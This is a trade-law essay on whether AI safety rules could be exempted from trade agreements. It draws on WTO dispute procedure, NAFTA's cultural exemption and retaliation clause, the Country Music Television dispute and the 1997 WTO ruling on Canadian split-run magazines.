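# Can AI safety rules be carved out of trade agreements? The NAFTA cultural exemption, the WTO magazines ruling and later cases

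## How trade agreements limit national rules and how a rule can be kept out

A trade agreement is a treaty in which governments promise to open their markets to one another. The oldest promises concern tariffs, the taxes a country charges on imports. Most agreements also limit what a government may do inside its own borders, because a law on labels, licences or product testing can shut out foreign sellers as effectively as a tariff. Governments that want to protect a particular law sometimes negotiate an exemption, or carve-out, which removes a sector or a type of measure from some or all of an agreement's obligations. Canada obtained a well-known one for its cultural industries, first in its 1989 free trade agreement with the United States and then in the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) of 1994. But the United States kept the right to retaliate against any measure the exemption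 protected.

Governments now face a similar choice over artificial intelligence. Outside the United States and China, a strict AI safety law would mostly bind foreign companies, so it would be a trade matter from the start.

The safety rules at issue take two forms. A mandated evaluation is a legal duty to have an AI model tested for dangerous abilities or behaviour, before or after its release. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them and run adversarial tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. A general-purpose model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A model-access rule makes developers open a model to inspectors, or limits who may release or use it. Under the AI Act's timetable, the European Commission, the EU's executive,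 can from August 2026 demand access to a model with systemic risk for its own evaluation, through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

### What the agreements forbid

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which has 166 members, administers the most widely shared trade rules. Its General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods, and its General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services. The WTO booklet *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* lists four core principles of the goods treaty. Under the most-favoured-nation rule, a government that gives one country better terms must immediately give the same terms to every member. Members cut their tariffs and commit themselves to the lower rates. Under the national treatment rule, they must treat foreign products no worse than comparable domestic ones. With defined exceptions, they may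 protect their industries only through tariffs, not import bans or quotas.

National treatment reaches furthest into domestic law. Article III of the *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT 1947)* (1947) applies to "laws, regulations and requirements" that affect the internal sale, purchase, transport, distribution or use of products. A law that never mentions foreigners can still breach the duty if in practice it burdens imports but not competing domestic products. In most countries, a testing requirement that applies only above a very high level of computing power would cover only foreign developers. Whether that treats them worse than comparable domestic firms depends on which firms count as comparable.

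Even a rule that does not discriminate can breach the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (the TBT Agreement). The agreement covers product requirements and conformity assessment, the testing, inspection or certification that shows a product meets them. Neither may restrict trade more than the government's aim requires. Members must also send one another their draft rules, build on relevant international standards and update a rule when the circumstances behind it change, according to the WTO Secretariat's *Trading with Intelligence* (2025), a report on AI and trade. The Secretariat thinks this leaves "ample policy space to regulate AI". No panel had tested that view when the report came out, because no government had brought a dispute over an AI measure.

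The TBT Agreement covers goods, so it clearly applies to the software inside a car or a toy, but it is much less clear whether it applies to a model that customers use over the internet. If such a model counts as a service, GATS governs it. Under GATS, a country must give national treatment only in the sectors listed in its schedule of commitments, and only to the extent stated there.

### How a dispute runs

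Only governments can bring WTO cases. The WTO Secretariat's *A unique contribution* describes the procedure, which starts with up to 60 days of consultations. If those fail, the complaining government asks the Dispute Settlement Body, on which every member sits, to set up a panel to give the first ruling. The defending government can block the first request, but if the complainant asks again at a later meeting, the Body sets up the panel automatically. China blocked a first request in February 2026, in an EU complaint about patent licensing (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

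A panel usually has three members, from countries outside the dispute. They take written arguments, hold two hearings and show both sides an interim report, aiming to finish within six months. Their report becomes binding when the Dispute Settlement Body adopts it, which happens within 60 days unless a party appeals or every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, where three of seven standing members review points of law and cannot reopen the evidence. A case is meant to take about a year, or fifteen months with an appeal, but many take longer.

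A panel cannot repeal a national law. The losing government has to do that itself, at once or within a "reasonable period of time". If it fails to, it must offer compensation, such as lower tariffs on goods the winner exports. If the two sides do not agree within 20 days, the winner may ask for authority to retaliate, typically by raising tariffs on the loser's exports. Retaliation should stay in the sector of the dispute where that is practical and effective, but it can otherwise extend to another sector or another agreement. A rule about software may therefore lead to higher tariffs on the losing country's steel or dairy exports.

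Most WTO complaints never go through the full panel process. By July 2005, only about 130 of nearly 332 had. Governments can also keep bargaining after a panel has reported. A panel reported on Turkish electric-vehicle measures in July 2026, and in November China and Türkiye were still asking for more time before the report's adoption, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

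### What the loss of the Appellate Body changes

The United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body since 2016, and since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear a case. On 24 November 2026, 132 governments proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies, and the United States again refused. It argues that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that WTO members had never negotiated, and has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

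A government that loses before a WTO panel can still appeal, even though the WTO's Appellate Body can no longer hear cases. Trade lawyers call this "appealing into the void". The dispute then stays unresolved and the winner cannot get authority to retaliate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Dispute Settlement in the WTO and U.S. Trade Agreements* (2024), a briefing for the US Congress.

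A recent American case went that way, as Naidu (2026) recounts in *Into the Void*. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave clean-energy projects a bonus tax credit if they used enough American steel and American components, and China complained in March 2024. The United States did not contest the breaches. Its only defence was the GATT exception for measures that protect public morals, which the panel rejected on 30 January 2026. The USTR, the office that conducts US trade policy, responded by promising to "always take necessary measures to support U.S. jobs". The United States appealed the following month, so the Dispute Settlement Body dropped the report from its agenda. The EU and Indonesia have used the same tactic. Kanth notes that both appealed a panel report on steel duties in November 2025, although the EU had pressed Indonesia to join a substitute court.

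That substitute is the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, whose participants agree to have arbitrators from a pool of ten hear appeals in disputes between them. It reached 62 WTO members and 60.4% of world trade when Cambodia joined in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). Canada, the EU, China and Mexico take part, and the United States does not. An EU challenge to a Canadian AI rule at the WTO could therefore end in a binding ruling, but in a case between Canada and the United States, the losing side could block the ruling by appealing.

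Panels still treat the Appellate Body's old decisions as implicitly authoritative, as Howse observes in *Unappealable but not Unappealing*. The 1997 magazines ruling would therefore matter to a panel today.

It is harder to establish how governments behave without an appeal court. In *Litigating Rivalry*, Comerma (2026) expects them to pick cases more carefully, to bargain over appeal rights before they litigate, and to depend more on bilateral power. Comerma bases this on earlier research into why states sue and does not measure it directly. The study does show that governments have kept filing complaints. It counts 327 against the United States, the EU, China and Russia between 1995 and September 2025, just over half of them against the United States.

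### Several agreements at once

A national rule has to satisfy every agreement its government has signed. The American tax credits breached three WTO agreements: GATT and the agreements on subsidies and investment measures. Free trade agreements add their own duties. Canada, for example, has obligations to the United States under both the WTO agreements and the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA, or CUSMA in Canada), which replaced NAFTA in 2020.

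When two agreements contain the same duty, the complaining government can sue under either one, but not both. It has good reason to choose the one where the defence is weakest. An exemption in a free trade agreement doesn't protect a rule before a WTO panel if the WTO treaty lacks that exemption. Canada could not rely on NAFTA's cultural exemption at the WTO, where its magazine measures failed.

The WTO's appeal court no longer functions, so a government that loses a WTO case can block the ruling by appealing. USMCA panels have no appeal stage, which removes that option. The negotiators also closed a loophole that had let a NAFTA government stall a case by refusing to help select the panel. Governments seldom used the old system (NAFTA panels decided three state-to-state cases), but the USMCA now offers the surer route to a ruling in a dispute between Canada and the United States. A USMCA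 panel would apply the wording of an exemption in that treaty directly.

Newer commitments on digital trade also limit AI rules. *The Evolution of Digital Trade Law* (Burri, Vásquez Callo-Müller and Kugler, 2024) examined 432 trade agreements concluded or signed between 2000 and November 2023. It found digital trade provisions in 214 of them, including 122 with a dedicated chapter. Such provisions are becoming more common, appearing in 44 of the 49 agreements dated 2020 or later. These counts somewhat overstate how much the agreements limit governments, because the paper also describes the commitments as shallow. But some are binding, including source-code clauses, which bar governments from demanding a program's source code as a condition of market access.

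### Four ways to keep a rule out of reach

An exemption is the most direct protection. It removes the obligation for the measures it covers, so a complainant has no breach to prove under that agreement.

A general exception keeps the obligation in place but excuses a breach if the measure serves a listed aim, such as protecting life or health, and meets set conditions. The defending government has to show this after its measure is challenged. Citing a worthy aim is not enough, as the tax-credit panel showed when it rejected the public morals defence.

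A security exception excuses measures that a state takes to protect its essential security interests. The United States wants each state alone to decide whether its measures qualify. Naidu objects that only states with enough geopolitical influence could use this right.

Finally, a government can choose not to make a commitment in the sector. Under GATS, it does this by leaving the sector out of its schedule. NAFTA and the USMCA instead apply their duties to services unless a country writes a reservation into an annex.

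Any member can invoke the general and security exceptions at any time because they are already in the WTO agreements. An exemption or a reservation needs the other side's consent, and a government that asks for one usually has to give something in return.

### Defeat in law and pressure outside it

All four devices address only whether another government can win a ruling against the rule. A trading partner can also use tariffs, threats or the terms of a new deal without seeking a ruling, and whether the rule can survive that pressure is a separate question.

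Brazil's position in late 2026 shows why the second matters. The United States imposed an extra 25% duty on Brazilian goods, with some exemptions, after an investigation under Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974, which lets the government act against foreign practices it considers unfair. A second investigation, into forced labour, led to a further 12.5% duty. WTO members have agreed to take their complaints to dispute settlement rather than judge and punish violations themselves. Brazil held consultations in September and asked for a panel on 24 November. The United States blocked the request, which it can do only once. Even if Brazil wins, an appeal could leave it without a remedy, and its exporters face the duties in the meantime.

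Governments also face gentler pressure long before a dispute, when they question one another's technical rules in the WTO's TBT Committee, often while the rules are still drafts. From March 2022 to June 2023 the committee discussed a concern about the EU's AI Act, including whether regulators might get access to the source code of AI systems during certification. Of some 56,000 measures that members had notified to the committee since 1995, about 830 drew a concern. Eleven TBT disputes went to a ruling. The WTO Secretariat takes this as evidence that discussion defuses conflict. It may be right, but the numbers would look much the same if governments had weakened their rules to make the objections go away.

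A country can thus keep a rule after a panel rules against it, as the United States did with its tax credits, or face retaliation that no panel has approved. Canada's cultural exemption addressed both legal challenges and retaliation, giving Canada legal protection and the United States a treaty right to retaliate whenever Canada relied on that protection.

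## The cultural exemption in NAFTA and its retaliation clause

Canada and the United States signed their free trade agreement in January 1988, and it took effect a year later. Article 2005 contains the cultural exemption. Paragraph 1 exempts "cultural industries" from all but four listed provisions of the agreement. Paragraph 2 lets either government take "measures of equivalent commercial effect" in response to actions that would have breached the agreement without paragraph 1. It applies "notwithstanding any other provision", so the agreement permits retaliatory tariffs that it would normally prohibit.

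### What the exemption covered

The four provisions that still applied were narrow. Both countries had to remove their tariffs on cultural goods, and CDCE (2018), a coalition of Canadian cultural organisations, gives the old duties on cassettes and records as an example. Both had to give copyright holders a right to payment when cable systems retransmitted their broadcast programmes. Canada had to repeal a tax rule that favoured advertising in newspapers and magazines printed or typeset in Canada. The last provision covered cases in which Canada forced a foreign company to sell a Canadian cultural business that it had acquired by taking over the parent firm.

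Article 2012 defines a cultural industry as an enterprise in one of five lines of business:

- publishing, distributing or selling books, magazines, periodicals or newspapers
- producing, distributing, selling or exhibiting film or video recordings
- producing, distributing, selling or exhibiting music recordings
- publishing, distributing or selling music in print or machine-readable form
- broadcasting to the public by radio, television, cable or satellite

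Firms that only print or typeset fall outside the definition. So do live theatre, museums and galleries, which nobody put on the list.

When Mexico joined Canada and the United States in NAFTA, the negotiators kept the 1988 agreement's cultural exemption instead of drafting a new one. Annex 2106, in the text published by the International Trade Administration (a US government agency), refers every measure "with respect to cultural industries", and any retaliation against it, back to the 1988 agreement. The two governments had suspended that agreement when NAFTA began, but its terms still governed culture between them. Canada and Mexico had the same rights against each other. The United States and Mexico had no cultural exemption between themselves, and Mexico protected its film and broadcasting rules with reservations. One reservation let it keep 30% of cinema screen time for Mexican films,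 according to Bernier's *Cultural Goods and Services in International Trade Law*.

The definition depends on a firm's business, regardless of the purpose of the law affecting it, and this caused arguments over borderline cases. Carlson (1997), in *The Country Music Television Dispute*, imagines Canada banning magazines with glossy, unrecycled covers, ostensibly to protect the environment. Carlson thinks the United States could challenge such a ban under NAFTA in the ordinary way, because the ban's goal is unrelated to cultural trade. The wording gives that view little support, since paragraph 1 exempts the industry whatever a government's reason for regulating it.

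A tribunal did rule on the opposite problem, a cultural aim pursued through a non-cultural business. Canada subsidised the delivery of Canadian magazines on condition that they travelled by Canada Post. The American courier UPS filed a claim under NAFTA's Chapter 11, which let foreign investors sue governments before arbitrators. The tribunal dismissed the claim in June 2007. According to Global Affairs Canada's *NAFTA*, the tribunal held that the subsidy fell within the cultural exemption and therefore outside NAFTA. It added that UPS and Canada Post were not in comparable circumstances anyway. One arbitrator, Ronald Cass, disagreed about the exemption. International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Extra! Extra! Canadian Periodicals Delivered Here* (2007) paraphrases him as asking what is cultural about Canada Post's red and blue truck as opposed to UPS's brown one.

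The same objection would apply to an exemption for AI developers if a safety law also covered firms that do not develop AI, such as cloud providers required to report large training runs.

### Why Canada wanted an exemption and the United States a right to respond

More than 80% of Canadians live within 100 kilometres of the American border, where US broadcasts and magazines reach them easily. In 1995 Canada's ambassador in Washington put the foreign share at over 64% of television programmes, 60% of books, 90% of records and 94% of films, nearly all of it American. Canada had responded with rules that openly discriminated against foreign media. According to Carlson, the main ones required broadcasters to fill 60% of their schedule, and half of prime time, with Canadian programmes, required Canadians to own at least 80% of any broadcaster, and barred businesses from deducting the cost of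 advertisements aimed at Canadians but placed in foreign media. A full national treatment duty would have outlawed such rules, and Canada asked for the exemption in 1987, during negotiations with the United States.

Baker and Wallace (1995) write in *Canada* that these rules looked more commercial than cultural from the American side. The United States had already retaliated against one of them. After a Section 301 investigation, it found in 1980 that the advertising rule discriminated against American border television stations, and in 1984 Congress passed a matching tax rule against Canadian broadcasters. An exemption alone would have left the United States in a weaker position than in those years. Canada could have kept favouring its own media, while the United States, having promised to remove its tariffs, could no longer have used them in response. Paragraph 2 restored its ability to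 retaliate with tariffs.

Paragraph 2 allows retaliation only against actions that the agreement would otherwise have forbidden, and the agreement's services chapter did not restrict subsidies. A 1988 House of Representatives report, quoted by Baker and Wallace, nevertheless assumed that the United States could retaliate against subsidies and "other forms of assistance" to Canadian cultural industries.

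### How retaliation works

Before retaliating, a government has to check whether the measure would breach the agreement if the cultural industry were not exempt. It also has to check the agreement's exceptions, because a measure that an exception excuses would not have been a breach. The 1988 agreement took over GATT's general exceptions and its permission for screen quotas, which reserve cinema time for national films. Bernier concludes that a screen quota that meets the GATT conditions does not need the cultural exemption. Such a quota therefore gives no right to retaliate. Similarly, if an AI safety law met the general exception for protecting life or health, the other side would have no right to retaliate under an exemption with a clause like Canada's.

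The retaliating government makes this judgement itself, at least at first. In the United States, the USTR does so under Section 301. At the WTO, a government must win a ruling and then get authority before it can retaliate, but Article 2005 requires neither step.

Lawyers disagree about whether a panel could review the retaliation, and any review would come only after the tariffs had started. Article 2011 of the agreement let a government complain that a measure had cost it an expected benefit, even if the measure broke no rule, but expressly excluded Article 2005 from such complaints. Bernier reports a view that this presumably prevented panels from reviewing retaliation at all, but also gives the counterargument that a response exceeding the harm does not conform to Article 2005, so a panel could hear a complaint about it. The counterargument seems stronger, because Article 2011 excluded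 only complaints about lost benefits. Johnson (2020), in *The CUSMA Cultural Exemption*, reaches a similar result for the comparable clause in the USMCA. Johnson, who advised Canada during the NAFTA negotiations, calls it a "self-help provision" that appears to bypass normal dispute settlement, but thinks Canada could ask a panel whether its measure really depended on the exemption and whether the response was equivalent.

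Paragraph 2 limits the size of retaliation, as Carlson notes, but does not confine it to the industry in dispute, and Section 301 expressly lets the USTR retaliate in any sector.

Retaliation still had a limit, because the words "any other provision of this Agreement" set aside only the agreement's own commitments. The United States could have withdrawn Canada's duty-free treatment and charged its ordinary WTO tariff without breaking any WTO commitment. If it had charged more than the maximum tariffs it had accepted at the WTO, Canada could have complained there, where the cultural clause had no force.

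### What "equivalent" could mean: an invented example

Neither the 1988 agreement nor NAFTA explains how to measure commercial effect. The following example uses invented numbers to show the difficulty.

Suppose Canada charges a 5% levy on the Canadian revenue of foreign film distributors, all of them American. With the levy in place, they earn C$2 billion a year and pay C$100 million. Without it, they would have sold C$40 million more. The United States decides to put a tariff on Canadian furniture. It imports C$1 billion of this furniture a year, and each percentage point of tariff cuts those imports by 2%.

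The USTR could try to collect as much duty on Canadian exporters' goods as Canada collects from the distributors. That would take a tariff of about 14%, which would reduce imports to roughly C$724 million and raise C$100 million. The USTR could instead match the sales lost on each side. The distributors lose C$40 million in sales, and a 2% tariff would cost the furniture makers the same amount. A third approach would match lost Canadian exports to the amount of the levy, which would take a 5% tariff.

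| What the tariff matches (invented figures) | Tariff on furniture | Duty collected | Canadian exports lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy paid, by duty collected | about 14% | C$100 million | C$276 million |
| Levy paid, by exports lost | 5% | C$45 million | C$100 million |
| Sales lost, by exports lost | 2% | C$19 million | C$40 million |

The highest of the three tariffs is about seven times the lowest, and a government could defend any of them as equivalent. The choice would matter less if a neutral body made it, but under paragraph 2 the retaliating government chooses, and any review comes later. A complainant might also count things the three leave out, such as the profits firms expected to make as they grew, or what they would earn if Canada dropped all its restrictions. American broadcasters made the second kind of claim in the first dispute that tested the clause.

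### Country Music Television, 1994–96

Country Music Television (CMT), a music video channel from Nashville, had been on Canadian cable since 1984 and had 1.9 million subscribers there by 1994. Under a 1984 policy of its own, Canada's broadcasting regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), could withdraw a foreign channel's authorisation if a Canadian channel competed with it.

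In February 1994 the CRTC opened hearings on 48 applications for cable channels. Most cable systems had space for about six more, so they were unlikely to carry two country music channels. On 6 June the CRTC (1994) licensed a Canadian country channel, The Country Network, which later went on air as New Country Network. The CRTC also removed CMT from the list of channels that cable companies could carry, from the end of the year. No other American channel lost its place. CNN, for instance, had stayed on Canadian cable when a Canadian news channel opened, apparently because nobody had objected to it.

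CMT went to court and lost. In December the Federal Court of Appeal held that the channel had known since 1984 that a Canadian competitor could displace it. CMT then petitioned the USTR and stopped playing videos by Canadian artists who had no contract with an American record company. On 1 January 1995 Canadian cable systems dropped the channel.

The USTR, Mickey Kantor, opened a Section 301 investigation on 6 February. USTR's *Initiation of Section 302 Investigation Concerning Certain Discriminatory Canadian Communications Practices* (1995) proposed to find the CRTC's policy "unreasonable or discriminatory" and a burden on American commerce. Under Section 301, a foreign practice can be unreasonable even if it violates no American legal right. The notice listed withdrawing trade concessions, putting duties on Canadian goods and restricting Canadian services as possible sanctions. It did not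 cite Article 2005. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Begins Probe of Canada's Cutoff of Broadcaster*, Kantor also pointed to Canada's moves against a Canadian edition of *Sports Illustrated* and its planned tax on blank tape.

In March, CMT and seven other American broadcasting companies asked for sanctions of US$750 million a year. According to Baker and Wallace, this was what the eight companies claimed they could earn annually in Canada without cultural restrictions. It is therefore an estimate of what Canada's whole broadcasting policy cost them, and the removal of CMT was a small part of that. CMT's annual cash flow from Canada was US$1.2 million. In mid-1994 Westinghouse, a part-owner of CMT, had called the financial effect of the decision insignificant because subscriptions barely covered marketing costs, though it had hoped for a small profit at around four million subscribers.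 A Westinghouse official later put the value of the CMT issue at perhaps US$100 million.

Kantor set a deadline of 21 June 1995. Press reports named likely targets: the telecommunications company Teleglobe, the cinema chain Cineplex Odeon, and MuchMusic, a Canadian music video channel with about 500,000 viewers in the United States. The USTR also asked the US communications regulator for a list of pending licence applications from Canadian-controlled companies. Copying Canada's measure exactly would have been difficult. Carlson doubts that the US government could lawfully have ordered cable companies to drop a channel, because the Constitution protects speech. Losing the American market would also have hurt MuchMusic far more than losing Canada hurt CMT, because MuchMusic was a much smaller business with a much smaller owner.

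On 22 June the two channels announced a joint venture. CMT would take 20% of the Canadian channel, the most Canadian law then allowed a foreigner to own, and another 13% if Canada relaxed the limit. The partners quarrelled over management, and CMT went back to Kantor in January 1996. On 6 February Kantor declared Canada's policies discriminatory but held off retaliation while talks continued, and the companies settled a month later. In April Canada raised the foreign ownership limit for holding companies in broadcasting to one-third. The CRTC (1996) approved the channel's new ownership on 29 July, and the channel took the CMT name that autumn. Carlson describes the final American stake as a third, while the Canadian Communications Foundation's *CMT (Country Music Television)* gives the share that CBS Cable acquired as 10%.

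The threat of sanctions got the company back onto Canadian cable as a minority partner but did not remove the policy. In its 1996 account of Canadian trade barriers, USTR noted that the discriminatory broadcasting rules remained in place and promised to watch how Canada treated other American channels.

### Did the United States have a right to retaliate?

Carlson argues that the CRTC's decision was lawful under NAFTA because cable television was a cultural industry, and that the United States could therefore respond with measures of equivalent commercial effect. This argument overlooks a condition in paragraph 2, which applies only to an action that would have breached the 1988 agreement if the exemption had not existed. It is doubtful that removing CMT would have done so.

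The 1988 agreement's services chapter required national treatment only for listed services, and cable television was not listed. Johnson finds few cultural services on the list, including the wholesale trade in books and magazines. The investment chapter had a matching gap, since its national treatment duty did not cover the running of businesses that supplied unlisted services. Johnson calls the two gaps a "double carve-out". Because no national treatment duty applied to Canada's measure, it needed no exemption and the right to retaliate never arose. Bernier had reached the same conclusion in the 1990s and wondered what legal basis the United States would have had for sanctions. Canada had also made no commitments on cultural services under GATS.

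Even if the list had included cable television, Canada could also have argued that the agreement protected its policy on competing foreign channels, because the policy came before it. According to Johnson, the services and investment chapters let both countries keep any non-conforming measure that already existed on 1 January 1989. The CRTC had announced the policy in 1984.

Although the legal case for retaliation was weak, Canada's side settled. Bernier attributes the settlement to the American "show of strength". The USTR did not need the clause, because Section 301 authorised sanctions in American law whether or not the trade agreement did.

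In testimony published on openparliament.ca, the cultural policy consultant Garry Neil argued that the NAFTA exemption reached only what the 1988 agreement covered and left "a giant hole that could easily have been exploited". NAFTA had far broader duties on services and investment than the 1988 agreement, so on his reading Canada's cultural measures would have been exposed to the new duties.

The text of Annex 2106 supports the opposite reading. It places any measure on cultural industries "exclusively" under the 1988 agreement, which should keep NAFTA's newer duties from applying to it. The UPS tribunal agreed in substance when it dismissed a claim under Chapter 11, a form of lawsuit that the 1988 agreement had not offered. Neil's worry is stronger as a point about drafting. When an exemption takes its scope from another treaty, lawyers have to reconcile two texts, and Bernier and an earlier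 commentary already disagreed about which agreement's definition of cultural industries applied. NAFTA's definition covers "persons", including individuals, while the 1988 definition covers only enterprises.

A country that never accepts national treatment for AI services can restrict foreign models without breaching the agreement, so a retaliation clause like Article 2005's would not apply. If it accepts national treatment and then exempts its safety rules, such a clause would give the other side a treaty right to respond.

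### A shield with a price, or a licence to retaliate

Bernier sums up Article 2005 by saying that a government may keep measures incompatible with the agreement if it "is ready to pay the price". On this reading the exemption is valuable because Canada had no duty to repeal a protected measure, however much it harmed American firms, and could weigh the harm from retaliation against the measure's value. The exemption also fully protected Canada against private investors. Paragraph 2 lets only governments retaliate, so UPS could not impose sanctions after it lost its case.

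On the less favourable reading, the exemption made retaliation easier. Without it, the United States would have had to win a panel ruling before withdrawing any benefits, but under the exemption it could withdraw them at once. Canada gained the legal right to keep its measure but gave up the delay and scrutiny that normally come before retaliation. That may be a poor exchange for a country whose exports depend heavily on one market.

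The cost of retaliation was also hard to know in advance, as the estimates in the CMT case show. This uncertainty can deter a government more than a known cost would. Bernier says Article 2005 restrained Canada, above all in film. Canada postponed and then dropped a law to control American film distributors, and replaced it with limits on new foreign distribution companies and on takeovers. A government task force on magazines took pains to show that its proposals complied with NAFTA, which would have been unnecessary under an unconditional exemption.

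CDCE reported in 2018 that nobody had ever exercised the right to retaliate. This could mean that the exemption protected Canadian culture with few drawbacks, or that the threat of retaliation deterred Canada from adopting measures that would have provoked it. The Library of Parliament noted in October 1999 that the two governments had settled their cultural disputes informally, outside the agreement's procedures. Together with the abandoned film law, this makes deterrence the more likely explanation, though it doesn't establish how many other measures Canada would have adopted under a stronger clause. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank, says Flora MacDonald, the communications minister in 1987, was not entirely honest in claiming that Canada had secured a cultural exemption, because the agreement changed Canadian cultural policies and restricted later ones.

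The American law implementing NAFTA requires the USTR to identify each year any act or policy affecting cultural industries that Canada adopted or expanded after 17 December 1992 and that the United States could act against under Article 2106. Unless the United States has already responded, the finding counts towards opening a Section 301 case. Bernier takes this requirement as a sign that Washington did not want other countries to copy the exemption.

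Canada was able to leave the retaliation clause out of its agreements with Israel and Chile, which took effect in 1997. Both agreements exempt cultural industries and do not allow measures of equivalent commercial effect in response. Neither partner had an entertainment industry on the American scale or much power over Canadian exports. The United States did not need Article 2005 to challenge Canada's cultural policies. On 11 March 1996, five days after the CMT settlement, it opened a case against Canada's magazine rules at the WTO, where Canada had no cultural exemption.

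## The WTO ruling on Canadian magazines, 1997

On 11 March 1996, the United States opened a WTO case against Canada over split-run magazines, editions that reuse a foreign magazine's articles and pictures but sell new advertising aimed at local readers. Canada protected its own magazines with cheap postage, an import ban and an 80% tax on split-run advertising. The WTO ruled against all three. NAFTA's cultural exemption explicitly covered magazine publishing, but it played no part in the case.

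### How split-runs make money

Canada told the WTO panel that its magazines earned about 60% of their revenue from advertising and 33% from readers, in arguments that Foreign Affairs and International Trade Canada, its foreign ministry, later published. A magazine with more readers can sell more advertising, spend more on its articles and so attract still more readers. Canada warned of the reverse, a "downward spiral" in which a magazine that loses advertising cuts its articles, loses readers and then loses more advertising.

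An American publisher has already paid for its articles out of sales at home, so a Canadian edition makes a profit once its Canadian advertising brings in more than the extra cost of producing it. The publisher can therefore charge advertisers less than a Canadian magazine that pays its writers from Canadian sales alone. The United States called this an ordinary economy of scale. It also told the panel that editorial content made up well under 20% of the cost of a consumer magazine in both countries, which would make the saving modest.

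The two governments also disagreed about how weak Canadian magazines were. Canada said foreign titles had 81.4% of newsstand circulation and just over half of the total circulation of English-language magazines for the general public. The United States, citing a Canadian government report, replied that Canadian publications made up 67.6% of the magazines sold in Canada in a year. Both governments may be right, because most Canadian magazines relied on subscriptions, not newsstands, and the 67.6% figure presumably includes French-language and specialist titles.

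### How Sports Illustrated got round the import ban

In 1961 a royal commission counted 76 American magazines with split-run or regional editions in Canada. In 1965 Canada banned imports of such editions under Tariff Code 9958. The code covered any edition with an advertisement aimed mainly at Canadians that did not appear in identical form in every edition in the magazine's home country. It also covered any magazine in which more than 5% of the advertising space indicated where in Canada, or on what terms, readers could buy something. If officials found a breach in one issue, the ban applied to the next four.

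The ban applied only to magazines that crossed the border. In January 1993 Time Warner announced a Canadian edition of *Sports Illustrated*, with advertisements aimed at Canadians. It sent most of the content electronically from the United States and printed the magazine in Canada, so customs officials had nothing to stop. Investment Canada, the agency that reviewed foreign investments, had told a Time Warner company in 1990 that the plan was consistent with the relevant section of its law.

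The government responded on 26 March 1993 by appointing a task force on the magazine industry. The task force estimated that 53 American consumer magazines and 70 business and trade magazines could enter Canada in the same way, and expected most of them to do so. It recommended a tax on split-runs, which became law on 15 December 1995. The last issue of *Sports Illustrated Canada* was dated 12 December. Time Warner went back to selling Canadians the American edition, and *WTO Rules Against Canada's Magazine Policy* (*Maclean's*, 1997) reported that the company openly urged Washington to take Canada to the WTO. *Maclean's*, a Canadian newsmagazine, had a stake in the outcome because the law protected it too.

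### The tax and the postal rates

The panel's report, *Canada – Certain Measures Concerning Periodicals* (1997), describes how the tax worked. An edition counted as a split-run if it circulated in Canada, shared more than 20% of its editorial material with editions that circulated mainly abroad, and carried at least one advertisement that did not appear in identical form in those editions. The tax was 80% of the value of all the advertisements in that issue. The publisher owed it, but if the publisher had no presence in Canada, a connected company, distributor, printer or wholesaler with a presence there owed it instead. Split-runs that had circulated before 26 March 1993, such as *Time Canada*, were exempt as long as they did not appear more often than before.

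The following invented figures show the effect on a single issue. Each magazine sells C$600,000 of advertising and C$400,000 of copies. The Canadian magazine pays for its own articles, and the split-run reuses articles that its American edition has already paid for.

| One issue (invented figures, C$) | Canadian magazine | Split-run without the tax | Split-run with the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 600,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 |
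| Copies sold | 400,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Printing, delivery and sales costs | −750,000 | −750,000 | −750,000 |
| Articles and pictures | −150,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Excise tax (80% of advertising) | 0 | 0 | −480,000 |
| Profit or loss | 100,000 | 250,000 | −230,000 |

Without the tax, the split-run could cut its advertising prices by a quarter and still earn as much as the Canadian magazine. With the 80% tax, it keeps 20 cents of each advertising dollar and would have to sell C$1.75 million of advertising to break even, nearly three times what it sells now, so it would close. A 25% tax would have been enough to cancel its advantage in this example.

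The tax also applied either in full or not at all. If the same edition shared 19% of its articles with the American one, it would owe nothing. It would also owe nothing if it reprinted the whole American edition, including the advertisements, because the tax did not cover foreign magazines that did not seek Canadian advertisers.

Canada Post, a state-owned corporation, charged foreign magazines mailed in Canada at least 43.6 cents a copy. Canadian magazines paid a commercial rate that started between 10.3 and 37.8 cents, depending on the destination. Those that met tests of Canadian ownership, printing and content paid a "funded" rate that started at 7.8 cents. The Department of Canadian Heritage covered the difference with a fixed payment to Canada Post, C$58 million for the eleven months to March 1997. Large foreign publishers could negotiate special rates, which applied to almost half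 of the foreign copies.

### Why the United States chose the WTO

The USTR opened a Section 301 investigation on the same day it asked for WTO consultations. Section 301 covers cases in which a foreign country denies American rights under a trade agreement (Federal Register, 1996), so a WTO ruling could also support sanctions under American law.

A NAFTA case would have offered the United States much less than a WTO case. Canada could have relied on the cultural exemption and kept its rules, though the United States could have retaliated. The trade harm would also have been hard to measure, because the ban had kept most split-runs out for thirty years. A WTO ruling would require Canada to change the measures themselves.

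NAFTA let the United States bring the dispute either under NAFTA or at the WTO, and the United States had not promised to refrain from challenging Canadian cultural measures under other treaties. GATT gives cinema films special treatment but has no wider cultural exemption.

According to *Maclean's*, Canada had tried and failed to obtain such an exemption in the talks that created the WTO. Its negotiators argued that Canada was safe anyway because it had not signed "a relevant clause", which presumably means it had made no commitments on advertising services under GATS. Browne, a commentator interviewed by Inter Press Service, thought Canada had assumed the WTO would recognise the exemptions in its free trade agreements.

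A three-member panel chaired by Lars Anell heard the case in October and November 1996. No other government joined. The panel's interim report leaked in January 1997, and the WTO circulated the final version on 14 March. Canada appealed on 29 April, and the United States then appealed too. The Appellate Body's report came out on 30 June.

### The import ban and the Article XX(d) defence

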